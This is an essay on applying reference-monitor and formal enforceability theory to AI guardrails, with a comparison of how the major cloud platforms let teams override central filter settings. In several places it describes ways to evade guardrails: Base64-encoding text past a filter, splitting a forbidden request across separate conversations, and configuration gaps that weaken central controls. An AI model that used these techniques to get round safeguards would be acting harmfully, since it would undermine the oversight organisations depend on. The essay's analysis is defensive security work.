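# Reference monitor principles applied to AI guardrails and model access

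## The reference monitor and its three requirements

A reference monitor is a checkpoint in a computer system that allows or denies every attempt by a user or program to reach data, a device or another program. The idea comes from American military computing of the early 1970s. A reference monitor must meet three requirements: every access must pass through it, the users and programs it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be simple enough for someone to show that it works. Organizations that use AI models now write policies on what their people and programs may do with the models, and they place software checks, called guardrails, around the models to enforce those policies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer guardrails with their cloud services. The three requirements are a fairly demanding test of whether anyone should rely on a guardrail.

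Suppose a company forbids its teams to send customer records to an AI model. A customer support worker who wants help answering a complaint pastes the whole letter into a chat window, including the customer's name, address and card number. The company may have no control between the chat window and the model to enforce its rule. If it has one, the support worker or a manager may be able to bypass it.

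### One machine, many users

In 1972, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. It usually cleared everyone who used a machine for the most secret material on it, and surrounded the system with locks, procedures and protected communication lines. This was expensive because it required separate computers for separate jobs and many background investigations. James Anderson, a consultant, studied the problem with a panel of specialists from universities, industry and government. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) guessed that a solution might save 20 to 40 percent of the cost of running the systems that handled classified data.

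Sharing a computer introduces a new kind of attacker, whom Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, called the malicious user. Anderson chose the term to avoid arguments about whether the person was a foreign agent or merely disgruntled. The malicious user already has an account, so he does not have to break in. He can also write programs. The main thing that keeps those programs away from other people's data is the operating system, which is itself a program with flaws. He looks for a flaw that gives him supervisory control. Then he can make the operating system fetch classified files for him, replace parts of it, or go straight to the file that lists the authorized users and often their passwords.

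Commercial systems had protections, but their designers had meant them to contain accidents. "Tiger teams", groups that tested systems by trying to break into them, had succeeded in every case the panel knew of. A failed attempt would have given Anderson little reassurance, because the system's security would still have been unknown.

An office filter may catch a letter that someone pastes carelessly but miss the same letter if someone trying to evade the filter first converts it to Base64, a common way of encoding data as plain characters. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists such encoded text among the content that Model Armor, Google's screening service, does not inspect.

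### The checkpoint

Anderson starts by defining which subjects may access which objects. Subjects are users and the programs that run for them. Objects are what they access, such as data, programs, devices, memory, and sometimes other subjects. The permissions can be written as a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted kinds of access, such as read, write or execute, in each cell. The reference monitor is the idea of something that checks every reference a subject makes to an object against this record. Anderson called the record a "list of authorized types of reference", and it is now commonly called the authorization database. He called the hardware and software that do the checking in a real machine the reference validation mechanism, though people often use "reference monitor" for both the idea and its implementation.

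Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describes protection in more everyday terms, as a wall around each object with a door in it and a guard who needs to know which people may enter and how to recognise them.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

1. It "must be tamper proof".
2. It "must always be invoked".
3. It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and someone must be able to assure that the analysis and tests are complete.

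Anderson thought tamper-proofing was too obvious a requirement to need much defence. Saltzer and Schroeder called constant invocation "complete mediation" and extended it beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also distrusted systems that save time by reusing an earlier approval, because the permission may have changed since. Anderson allowed programs to run without the check only if they were treated as part of the security machinery, which meant they too had to be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. In the second volume, Anderson equated smallness with being "capable of being proved to be correct".

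Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet, as Anderson found when he applied them to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware had a bounds register, a kind of reference monitor that kept each user's program inside its own stretch of memory. But a program had to ask the operating system to read input or print a result, and most of the operating system ran with the bounds check off, so the check did not always run. Treating all of GCOS III as the reference monitor would include that unchecked code, but the monitor would then be 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, too large to test completely. It would not be tamper-proof either, since a number of penetration exercises had already succeeded against GCOS III. An AI guardrail that exempts some parts of a system can likewise be redefined to include them, but this makes the guardrail larger and harder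 to test.

The concept also assumes that the system knows who each user is at all times, that someone protects the equipment and the communication lines, and that the hardware works. Anderson left all of this to other techniques.

Engineers went on to build systems along these lines, and the requirements survive almost word for word in AC-25, part of the catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* specifies a monitor that is "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough" for people to analyse and test. It keeps Anderson's clause about completeness and leaves a blank for the organization to name the access policies to enforce. NIST explains smallness as "verifiable", which is closer to its purpose. The accompanying discussion is narrower than the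 original. It places the mechanism in an operating system and bases decisions on the identity of subjects or their groups, whereas Anderson's list could also depend on a program's function, and he saw no limit on the situations the principles could cover. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a reference page, shows the control in none of NIST's baselines, the starting sets of controls for systems of low, moderate or high impact, so an organization that uses only those sets will not encounter it.

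### One request, from caller to log

A model call is one request to an AI model together with its response. The caller, whether a person, a program or an AI agent, is the subject. The model endpoint, meaning the network address at which the model answers, is the object. The guardrail's configuration takes the place of the authorization database, and the guardrail service is the mechanism that consults it. With every check in place, the support worker's letter would travel like this:

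1. The system checks who is calling. A rule can apply to a person only if the request carries that person's identity. Microsoft, for instance, requires a token from Entra ID, its sign-in service, before the data security policies of its Purview product can attach to a user's interactions. If the chat tool calls the model under one shared key, the checkpoint sees the tool and not the support worker.
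2. An input screen reads the prompt. On Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the guardrail evaluates the prompt against all its configured policies in parallel, as AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains. If the guardrail intervenes, the caller gets a preset message and the service discards the inference.
3. The model runs and produces a response, a step that engineers call inference. If the card number has got this far, the breach of the company's rule has already happened.
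4. An output screen reads the response. Bedrock returns it unchanged, replaces it with a blocking message or masks the sensitive parts. The customer can choose the action separately for prompts and for responses, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.
5. A log records what happened, if somebody has turned it on. Model Armor stores none of the content unless the customer enables logging. In its "inspect only" mode a log entry is the sole effect of a violation, and the letter goes through.

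Only the identity check and the input screen can prevent a violation of a rule about what may be sent to the model. Google Cloud states that a blocked prompt does not go to the model. AWS says the service discards the inference, which leaves it less clear whether the model had begun processing the prompt. The log can at best reveal the breach later. Saltzer and Schroeder called this compromise recording and compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy cabinet, where the thief gets the papers but the owner sees the damage. They added that computer designers seldom relied on it because a clever attacker can undo the traces.

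Google's service also splits the guard between Model Armor, which returns a verdict, and the service that called it, which has to do the blocking. NIST notes in a neighbouring control, AC-24, that one component may decide and another enforce. But a verdict doesn't mediate access if the application can ignore it. By Anderson's reasoning about exempt programs, the application is then part of the checkpoint and has to meet the same requirements.

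The analogy with Anderson's 1972 reference monitor is weakest at the authorization database. Each cell in Anderson's table holds a definite permission, such as one user's right to read a particular file. A guardrail's configuration mostly holds descriptions of forbidden content, each with a confidence threshold. Model Armor's thresholds run from "high", which flags only near-certain violations, to "low and above", which also flags slight indications and so stops more harmless text. The same support worker, using the same model, may therefore have one letter allowed and the next blocked, because the decision depends on an estimate of whether the text contains a customer record. Saltzer and Schroeder had already described control by content, using the example of a file in which a user may see only salaries under $15,000, but they left the topic to current research. Their salary rule needs no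 such estimate because it depends on a number in a known field. Later formal models of policy examined which rules a monitor can enforce at all.

### Four things called guardrails

People use the word "guardrail" for trained refusals, system-prompt instructions, classifiers around the model and fixed rules at a gateway, and these operate at different points in the system.

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, mentions this training alongside the filters that developers put on inputs and outputs after release. Trained refusals do little for the company in the example, because the model's developer chose them without this company's customer list in mind and the model can refuse only after it has received the letter.

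The company could write its own rule into the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with each conversation. AWS's *Concepts* defines these as instructions that configure the model's behaviour, but the model may not follow them. It also receives the rule together with the input that the rule tells it to reject. In *Ring-0 by Default*, a study of AI agents, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) concluded that rules in a prompt satisfy none of Anderson's criteria.

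A classifier is a trained model that estimates whether a text or image falls in a prohibited category. Microsoft builds its guardrails on classifiers. Each guardrail is a named collection of controls, and each control specifies a risk, the points at which to scan for it and the action to take. Microsoft supports four scan points: the user's input, the final output, the request an agent proposes to send to a tool and the content the tool returns. The last two are still in preview and apply to agents, which act through software tools. The classifier is separate from the main model, and the support worker's conversation with the main model does not serve as instructions to it.

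A gateway is a server that requests pass through on their way to a model. InfoQ (2025) described how Google's Apigee gateway expresses its controls in an XML-based policy language and enforces them at the proxy, for models from several suppliers. One such control is a quota on tokens, the small units of text that models process. The company might add a rule that rejects any message with sixteen digits in a row. A fixed rule like this gives the same result every time, and a person can read it. It is also crude, because it stops the card number but lets the customer's name, address and complaint through.

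Products mix the two approaches. An Apigee policy, for example, can call Model Armor. In practice, the approaches differ partly in speed. A check that consults a model must wait for it at each decision, and *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives this delay as the reason such checks run only on conversation turns, not on every tool call.

Only the classifiers and the gateway rules are outside the model, so only they are guardrails in the strict sense of checks that the governed model does not carry out on itself. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant pattern in defences for agents. Being outside the model is not enough, however. If the chat tool can reach the model without calling the classifier, the arrangement fails the requirement of complete mediation, as GCOS III did.

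### Who sets the rule, and what happens when the check breaks

Suppose the company has a card-number filter at its gateway. If each team may switch the filter off for its own projects, the control is discretionary, Saltzer and Schroeder's term for controls that the creator of an object may change. If the security office sets the filter for everyone and no team can loosen it, the control is mandatory, although teams may still add their own restrictions. The distinction depends on who has authority over the rule, not on how strict it is. A team may run a very strict discretionary filter and still switch it off when a deadline approaches.

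Filters can also fail because the service behind one may time out while the support worker waits. The guardrail fails open if the system then lets the letter through, and fails closed if the system refuses it. Failing closed protects the records but leaves the support team without its tool until somebody repairs the service, so a company can reasonably choose to fail open.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that access rules list what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. A mistake in a list of permitted actions tends to block a legitimate request, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to allow something it shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Content filters for AI models mostly block what they recognise as forbidden and pass everything else. For example, a filter that doesn't recognise a company's format for customer numbers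 will let those records out without logging a problem.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for the policy to hold. Anderson included people because a programmer could leave a hidden "trap door" in an operating system. He wanted cleared staff to write the security functions in a secure environment, and he wanted independent checks on the compilers that turned their code into a running program. The company's trusted computing base includes the gateway, the filter, the sign-in service that the identity check depends on, whoever administers the filter's settings, and any application that has to carry out the filter's decisions. If the company uses Bedrock, it also includes the people at AWS who update the models behind Bedrock's filters. AWS makes these updates periodically, without any action by the customer, and advises customers to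 keep testing.

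## Which usage rules a monitor can enforce

A checkpoint can meet all three of Anderson's requirements and still be unable to enforce a rule that depends on something it cannot observe. Military secrecy rules rarely had this problem, because people had assigned each document a classification and each person a clearance long before a computer had to compare the two.

### Reading a label

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began to turn those secrecy rules into mathematics at MITRE, a research contractor to the US government. In the finished model every subject has a clearance and every object has a classification. Both come from one set of levels, and the symbol ≥ means "is at least as high as". A subject also has a current level, which can be lower than its clearance. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated the rules in modern notation. For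 a subject u and an object n, they amount to this:

- **No read up:** u may read n only if clearance(u) ≥ classification(n).
- **No write down:** u may write to n only if classification(n) ≥ level(u), and may read n only if level(u) ≥ classification(n).

Suppose a system has two levels, secret and public, and an analyst has a secret clearance. While she works at the secret level, she can read both a secret report and a public notice, but she can write only to the report. If she drops to the public level, she can edit the notice but can no longer read the report. She can still add to the report, since that only moves information upward. A clerk with a public clearance can never read the report.

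Bell and LaPadula banned writing down because they were worried about programs, even those run by an analyst who would never copy a secret into a public notice herself. A malicious program that runs with her rights can read a secret report legitimately and then copy it somewhere public without breaking the rule on reading. Bell and LaPadula exempted "trusted subjects", which could be relied on to put information only where it belonged, and working systems came to need many such exceptions.

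The company's ban on sending customer records to an AI model is a rule against writing down, which means writing to a lower security level. The records are secret objects, the outside model is a public one, and a prompt is a write. A monitor that followed Bell and LaPadula would stop any program working at the level of the customer database from sending anything to the model. It would also stop the Base64 version of the letter, because encoding the text does not change the level of the program that read it.

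A system can provably follow such rules even if the rules are bad. Under Bell and LaPadula's "Basic Security Theorem", a system stays secure if it starts secure and no step breaks the rules. McLean (1985), in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, reversed the rule on writing, so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files, and proved the same theorem for the result. The company's monitor could likewise enforce a badly chosen rule flawlessly.

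### Inferring the label

Classical mandatory access control compares two labels that already exist. The support worker's letter has no label, and a guardrail must infer one from the meaning of the text for every prompt before it can make the comparison.

In 1976, Bell and LaPadula described their model as "protection of information containers rather than of the information itself". The model therefore misses the case where the support worker reads a paper letter and types out what he remembers, because no container moves and the words carry no label. A content filter may catch him, but it can be wrong about any letter, whereas a label is wrong only when somebody has attached the wrong one or failed to update it.

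Some designs return to security labels. *enclawed* (2026), a design for hardening the gateways of personal AI assistants, adopts Bell-LaPadula as its main access rule because the chief risk is disclosure of regulated data and because the host, not the user, must impose the policy. This suits a hospital or a bank, whose staff already sort data into tiers. But labels are hard to track once a model has read the data, because its answer may draw on anything in the conversation. A cautious tracker therefore gives the answer every label in the conversation, then passes those labels on to anything the answer influences. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

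### Violations that show in time

Even with perfect labels, a monitor could not enforce some rules. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do later or would have done with different inputs. Schneider put reference monitors and firewalls in this class and proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A safety property, a technical term unrelated to AI safety, is a rule that a run of the program breaks at some definite step, after which no later step can undo the violation.

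The proof takes three conditions. Write ok(r) when a run r passes the monitor's test.

1. The monitor has one run in front of it, so the rule must be a test on single runs. A system obeys the rule exactly when ok(r) holds for each of its runs r.
2. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a failing run continue in the hope that it will come right. If ok(p) is false for a partial run p, it is false for every continuation of p.
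3. The monitor must act after finitely many steps. If ok(r) is false, then ok is already false for the first i steps of r, for some number i.

No halting monitor can enforce the rule "a reply must eventually come". A run in which no reply ever comes breaks the rule, so by condition 3 some finite beginning of that run breaks it too. By condition 2, every continuation of that beginning must also break the rule. But in one continuation the reply arrives at the next step, which obeys the rule, so the rule cannot satisfy both conditions.

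Noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs make no difference to public outputs, fails condition 1. Let a and b be two runs with the same public inputs, different secrets and different public outputs. A system that can only produce a leaks nothing, because its output never varies, so ok(a) must hold. By the same reasoning, ok(b) must hold. Under condition 1, a system that can produce both runs is then acceptable, even though it leaks.

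*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free, but nothing it tells them may depend on why the user is busy. In one run the busy block on the calendar is a confidential interview, in the other it is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers different slots. Every slot it offers is free, so neither run contains a fault by itself. A monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will therefore catch none of these violations, however intelligent it is. Nine language models approved almost all the actions when asked to judge them one by one, but flagged the problem when shown both runs together. None of the six guardrails surveyed in the paper compares runs. Comparison is also harder when the model's answers vary randomly, because a difference between two runs may be due to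 chance, and the monitor needs many samples to find a leak.

A stricter rule can sometimes replace one that a monitor cannot enforce. Schneider's running example is a ban on sending any message after the program has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. The ban stops later messages from leaking the file's contents, but it also blocks every harmless message after the read. The equivalent rule for the scheduling assistant would block all proposals once the assistant had seen why the user was busy, which would make it nearly useless.

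Even some safety properties cannot be enforced by halting the program. The rule "No user waits more than thirty seconds" is broken at a definite moment, but time keeps passing after the program halts. Schneider pointed out that the same limit is enforceable if it is counted in program steps.

Access control passes all three conditions, and so do many rules that need some memory. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) applied the theory to an assistant that sends email and moves money. A daily cap on payments to each recipient requires one running total per recipient, and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access requires remembering only that access was revoked. Ray's third rule, never to email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list, has the same logical form, but someone or something must judge whether the text contains personal data. Ray proved that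 a gate acting before irreversible actions enforces exactly the safety properties it has the memory to track, provided the yes-or-no facts supplied to it are correct. For the personal data rule, one of those facts comes from a fallible judge. The gate reliably blocks what the judge flags, but if the judge is wrong, it can let through an email the rule forbids or block one the rule allows.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

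Schneider's monitor can only halt a program, but real guardrails do more. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) described monitors that can also suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action the program never took. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that this makes more rules enforceable.

Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program which does anything must eventually write an audit record. A halting monitor cannot enforce this rule, for the same reason that it cannot enforce an eventual reply. An edit automaton can, by holding back the program's actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect. It releases them all when the program writes the audit record. If the program never writes one, the actions never take effect. This method works for what they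 call renewal properties, in which an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable state.

A monitor can hold an action back only if it can pretend to the program that the action has happened. It cannot do this with an email if the program needs the reply before it can continue. In Ray's related example, a monitor can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" if it may hold each payment until the confirmation comes. A gate that must allow or block each payment immediately cannot enforce this rule, because it cannot recall the money, and blocking every payment would also block those that were about to be confirmed. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) build a monitor for AI agents that holds actions back.

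Guardrails on ordinary model calls already do some limited editing, as when Bedrock masks a card number and so substitutes one output for another. According to Ray's analysis, substitution can spare users some unnecessary refusals but does not make any more rules enforceable. A gateway that holds a response until the output screen has checked all of it is closer to an edit automaton. Editing does not help enforce noninterference, because the monitor still observes only one run.

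### Proofs about judging meaning

We have assumed so far that the monitor can tell whether a given text is forbidden, but two groups of researchers have proved limits on this ability too.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a filter that judges the meaning of a model's output must either block everything or pass everything if three assumptions hold: the model can carry out any reversible rewriting that a user describes, the filter cannot know which rewritings the user can undo, and a disguised version of a forbidden text counts as forbidden. The paper concedes that models often made mistakes in following such instructions, but notes that a model with a code interpreter could meet the first assumption.

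They also drew on Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour falls into a given class. The theorem is relevant to prompts that contain code, though strictly it applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory.

Several kinds of control remain possible despite these results. A filter can still check for fixed patterns, such as a list of banned words, although disguised text will pass. A company can restrict the model to answers it approved in advance, which is secure but removes most of the reason for using a model. It can also control who has access and monitor how they use it. Glukhov and colleagues recommend this approach, which treats the matter as a security problem. They also warn that a user can evade any filter that checks only single exchanges by asking for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembling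 the forbidden whole from them.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) covers filters that have no access to the model's internals. Its theorems assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time.

- **Prompts:** for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.
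- **Outputs:** for every model there is a second one, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful by some standard and yet indistinguishable from the first model's outputs to any efficient filter, even a filter that runs for longer than the model.

Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe, but their theorems prove only that some models defeat every such filter. These models are special constructions, which Ball and colleagues themselves call contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real ones, and cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves used a seemingly artificial flaw to take more than $60 million. The precedent is a reason to distrust any vendor who guarantees that a filter will work on every model, though it does not show that a filter fails on the particular model a company has bought.

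The theorems also do not rule out filters that can inspect the model's internals, or prompt filters as powerful as the model, though Ball and colleagues ask who would then vouch for the filter. They also say that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. A card number in a reply is one example.

Both sets of results concern people who are trying to get past the filter. The support worker isn't trying to evade it and pastes the letter as it stands, so a classifier with ordinary error rates may well stop him. The proofs matter much more for a rule that somebody has a strong motive to break.

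### Six clauses of a usage policy

Schneider showed that several monitors working together enforce the combination of their rules. A company can therefore check each clause of its usage policy separately. Here are six clauses of a typical policy, with what a monitor would need to observe for each.

| Clause | What the monitor must observe | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Approved models only | The model that the request names | Fixed rule |
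| No customer records | Where the text came from, or what it means | Fixed rule for labelled sources and known formats, classifier for the rest |
| No weapons advice | What the prompt and response mean | Classifier |
| Human review of hiring decisions | Whether a person considered the case | Fixed rule that demands a recorded approval; the quality of the review is outside the call |
| No deception | What is true, and what the sender knows | Classifier for a few obvious forms; mostly outside the call |
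| Lawful purpose only | What the caller will do with the answer | Outside the call |

The clause on approved models is ordinary access control of the kind Anderson described. The gateway looks up the caller and the model in a table and refuses the call if the entry is missing. Its weak point is coverage, because using a model on a private phone doesn't go through the gateway.

How the company enforces the clause on customer records depends on how letters reach the model. If the support tool fetches them from the complaints database, it can label them, and the monitor only has to check the label. If staff paste them in, a fixed rule can catch card numbers and customer numbers in the company's format. A classifier has to look for everything else, including descriptions that identify a customer without a name or number, such as "the woman in Leeds whose boiler exploded in March".

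Weapons advice has no fixed format and usually no label, so a classifier must judge the text. Some callers will try to evade the classifier, so the results of Glukhov and colleagues apply fully. A caller who spreads a project over twenty innocent-looking conversations can break the rule without making any call that a monitor could fairly refuse. The company can reduce the risk by tying calls to named people and reviewing each person's use over time.

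Whether a monitor can enforce a rule about hiring decisions depends heavily on the rule's wording. "Someone must review every decision" sets no deadline for the review, so a monitor that can only halt the system cannot enforce it. "No rejection letter goes out without a recorded approval" is violated at a definite step, when the letter is sent, so a gate can enforce it if the letters pass through that gate. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies how a gate can demand evidence of outside facts, such as an approval, before it releases an action, but states explicitly that this does not establish that the evidence is true. A manager who clicks "approve" on two hundred rejections in five minutes still creates two hundred valid records. A recruiter can also bypass the gate by reading the model's ranking and phoning only the top five candidates. *Enforceable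 Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and the gate can neither prevent nor observe the phone call.

Whether a text is deceptive often depends on facts that aren't in it. "We have had no reports of this fault" may be honest in one sales email and a lie in another, depending on the company's complaint files. A classifier might catch a chatbot that claims to be human. The company can also replace part of the clause with something a monitor can do by itself, such as adding a notice to every message saying that an AI system wrote it. Ligatti and colleagues call this kind of action an insertion.

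The clause on lawful purpose is the hardest to turn into a check. A request for someone's current address looks the same whether the caller wants to serve court papers or harass an old neighbour. The company can make callers declare a purpose and let each purpose open only certain data, and a fixed rule can enforce both. Checking that an answer depends only on what the declared purpose allows would require comparing runs, as with the scheduling assistant. No monitor can tell from the request whether the declared purpose is the real one, but if the declaration is recorded, an investigator can later hold the caller to it.

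## Whose guardrail setting wins on the major clouds

A company can choose a suitable filter for every clause of its usage policy and still have a team running a weaker one. On the large cloud platforms, a security office can set a filter for the whole company, and a team can set its own for a single application. Each platform therefore needs a rule for combining the two. Amazon applies the stricter filter. Google and Microsoft mostly let the team's setting replace the central one, then check or report some of the results.

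### When a central setting is mandatory

To test whether a platform makes the central setting mandatory, so that no team can loosen it, let o be the strictness of the organization's setting, l the strictness of the local one, and e(o, l) the strictness of the filtering that actually takes place. The central setting is mandatory only if

e(o, l) ≥ o for every l that a team can choose.

"Every l" includes the cases where the team leaves the setting blank or switches the filter off. If even one permitted choice brings e below o, the central setting is discretionary, even if no team has made that choice.

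Strictness here means how much a filter blocks. For filters that grade harmful text, a scale from 0 to 3 is enough:

- 0 blocks nothing
- 1 blocks only the most severe text
- 2 also blocks medium text
- 3 also blocks mild text

A filter that flags a message but lets it through has a strictness of 0, however sensitive it is. Some filters can't be compared on a single scale because they block different kinds of content, such as violence and card numbers. One of these filters is "at least as strict" as another if it blocks everything the other would block.

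A platform that always applies the stricter setting has e = max(o, l), which is never below o. If the local setting replaces the central one, e = l, and the condition fails whenever a team chooses a laxer setting. Many products use a variant in which the central setting applies until a team sets its own. This fails too, but the failure is harder to notice because the central setting looks mandatory until a team changes it. A company could run that way for a year before finding out.

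### Amazon Bedrock

AWS has built two kinds of enforcement for Bedrock guardrails. In March 2025 it added a condition key, bedrock:GuardrailIdentifier, to Identity and Access Management (IAM), the service in which AWS customers specify who may do what. A condition key is a fact about a request that an IAM rule can test, in this case which guardrail the request names. An administrator can therefore allow the support application to call models only if it names the company's guardrail, and Bedrock rejects a request that names a different one, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025).

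The condition key passes the test because a team must either use the central guardrail or have its requests refused. It is a little clumsy, though, because developers have to put the right identifier into each application, and a team that must name the central guardrail cannot name its own stricter one in the same place.

The newer method adds the guardrail to the call automatically. AWS customers often divide their work among many accounts, grouped into organizational units under one management account. The security office creates a guardrail in the management account, fixes a numbered version of it and names that version in a "Bedrock policy". It then attaches the policy to the whole organization, a unit or a single account. Bedrock applies the guardrail to model calls from every account the policy covers, even if a developer didn't request one. AWS ended the preview in April 2026, according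 to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). An account's administrator can also apply a guardrail automatically to all of that account's model calls in one region, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* explains.

A request may still name its own guardrail, which Bedrock runs alongside any set by the organization and the account. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) calls the result a union, "with the most restrictive control taking precedence". If the central guardrail blocks violence and the team's guardrail blocks discussion of competitors' prices, Bedrock blocks both. If both guardrails contain a violence filter, the stricter one applies. If o, a and r are the strictness set by the organization, the account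 and the request, the effective strictness is e = max(o, a, r), so the team can't lower it below o.

The union covers guardrails, but not the Bedrock policies that select them. A company may attach one policy to the whole organization and another to its marketing unit. AWS then merges the two into one effective policy for each marketing account, before any guardrail runs. AWS's *Inheritance operators* describes an operator called @@assign, which replaces an inherited value with a new one. By default, a lower policy may use it on anything it inherits, and AWS includes Bedrock policies among the types that support these operators. The marketing policy can therefore replace the company's strict guardrail with a lax one, and for that step the formula is e = l.

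A lower policy can also change which models the central guardrail covers. A Bedrock policy can list models to include and models to exclude, and a model on both lists is excluded, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*. A lower policy that adds a model to the exclusion list therefore removes the central guardrail from that model.

Administrators can close both gaps by specifying in the higher policy that lower ones may use no operators. This locks the higher policy's values, and no lower policy can undo the lock. But the lock is optional, and AWS's basic example of a Bedrock policy doesn't include it. AWS's visual editor offers only @@assign, so an administrator has to write the lock into the policy's text by hand.

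An ordinary product team could not exploit this, because only the management account or a delegated administrator can manage Bedrock policies, and AWS requires the guardrail to belong to the management account. A regional IT office with delegated rights might be able to exploit it. Without the lock, then, the central guardrail is mandatory for product teams but discretionary for delegated administrators, which may be acceptable to a company that trusts its regional offices.

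### Google Model Armor

On Google Cloud, an organization contains folders, which contain projects, and a team usually works inside a project. Model Armor keeps its filter settings in templates, which are named configurations that an application can use. "Floor settings" are supposed to set a minimum for these templates. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* said that they "help prevent developers from compromising security standards".

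But a project can set its floor below the organization's. According to Google Cloud's current *Configure floor settings*, when two floors conflict, the one set lower in the hierarchy takes precedence. A project can inherit the floor from above, override it with a custom floor, or disable inherited floors. In the notation above, e = l, and l may be 0.

Google Cloud illustrates the rule with a folder that requires a filter for malicious web addresses. A project inside the folder requires detection of prompt injection, which is text designed to make a model disobey its instructions. Every new template in the project must include prompt injection detection. Google Cloud doesn't say in this example whether the templates also need the folder's web address filter, but they probably don't, because it says that custom settings override any inherited floor.

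Applications can also override the floor. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a program that calls a Gemini model can name a template in its request, and that template replaces the floor for that call. If a customer has configured both a floor and the platform's built-in safety filters, however, both run and the more restrictive outcome applies, according to the same page. Google can evidently enforce the stricter of two results, but it does not do so between a template and the floor.

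The organization's floor also does not screen Gemini calls by itself. Somebody has to turn on the Gemini integration in each project, and Google Cloud starts it in a mode that inspects calls without blocking them. A company with two hundred projects has to configure each one before its central filter blocks calls in all of them. A script can make the changes quickly, but they are still project settings, which override the organization's.

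#### Checking templates against the floor

Google does limit what a template can contain. When someone creates or updates a template, Model Armor compares its strictness, t, with the floor that applies in the project, f, and refuses to save the template if t < f. A developer who names a new template in a request therefore cannot go below f. If f could never be lower than o, this check would nearly make the central setting mandatory.

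However, the project can lower f by choosing a custom floor, or remove it by choosing "Disable". The check then has no strict floor to compare a new template with.

Another gap is that a lax template remains if a team saved it before the security office set the floor. Google reports it as a high-severity finding in Security Command Center, its security dashboard, for customers on the Premium or Enterprise tier. Google Cloud describes no automatic correction, so the team can apparently keep using the template until somebody responds to the finding.

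For the company that wants to keep customer records away from AI models, the most serious gap concerns Sensitive Data Protection, the service that Model Armor uses to find personal data such as card numbers. The floor does not check templates' settings for this service, so a developer could leave the card-number filter out of a new template without causing a violation. The violations that Google Cloud does list are missing filters and confidence thresholds that are too lax. The list does not mention templates that only inspect content, so a template with every required filter might pass the check without blocking anything.

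In October 2026, Google added a stronger check. Companies can use custom organization policies to require certain filters, such as prompt injection detection, in every new or updated template, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. An administrator needs a role on the organization itself to manage these policies (Google Cloud, *Create organization policies*), so a project owner cannot remove the requirement by disabling the floor.

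Like the floor comparison, the new check runs when someone saves a template. Google Cloud's *Create custom organization policy constraints* explains that a constraint on updates blocks any change to a resource that already breaks it, unless the change fixes the problem. A team can therefore leave an old, lax template as it is, but cannot edit it for another purpose and keep it lax.

More importantly, an application doesn't have to use a template. If the project has no floor and the request names no template and sets no safety filters, Google Cloud applies neither Model Armor nor the platform's filters, so the only protection left is the model's own behaviour. A team that disables its floor and leaves the template out of its request therefore has e = 0, however strict the organization's template policy. The October change made it harder to write a bad template, but Google's rules still fail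 the condition.

### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft's classifiers grade text as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The customer chooses the grade at which filtering starts. A threshold of "low" catches low, medium and high, so it is the strictest setting and scores 3 on the scale used here. "High" catches only text graded high and scores 1. Microsoft says the default is "medium", which filters medium and high.

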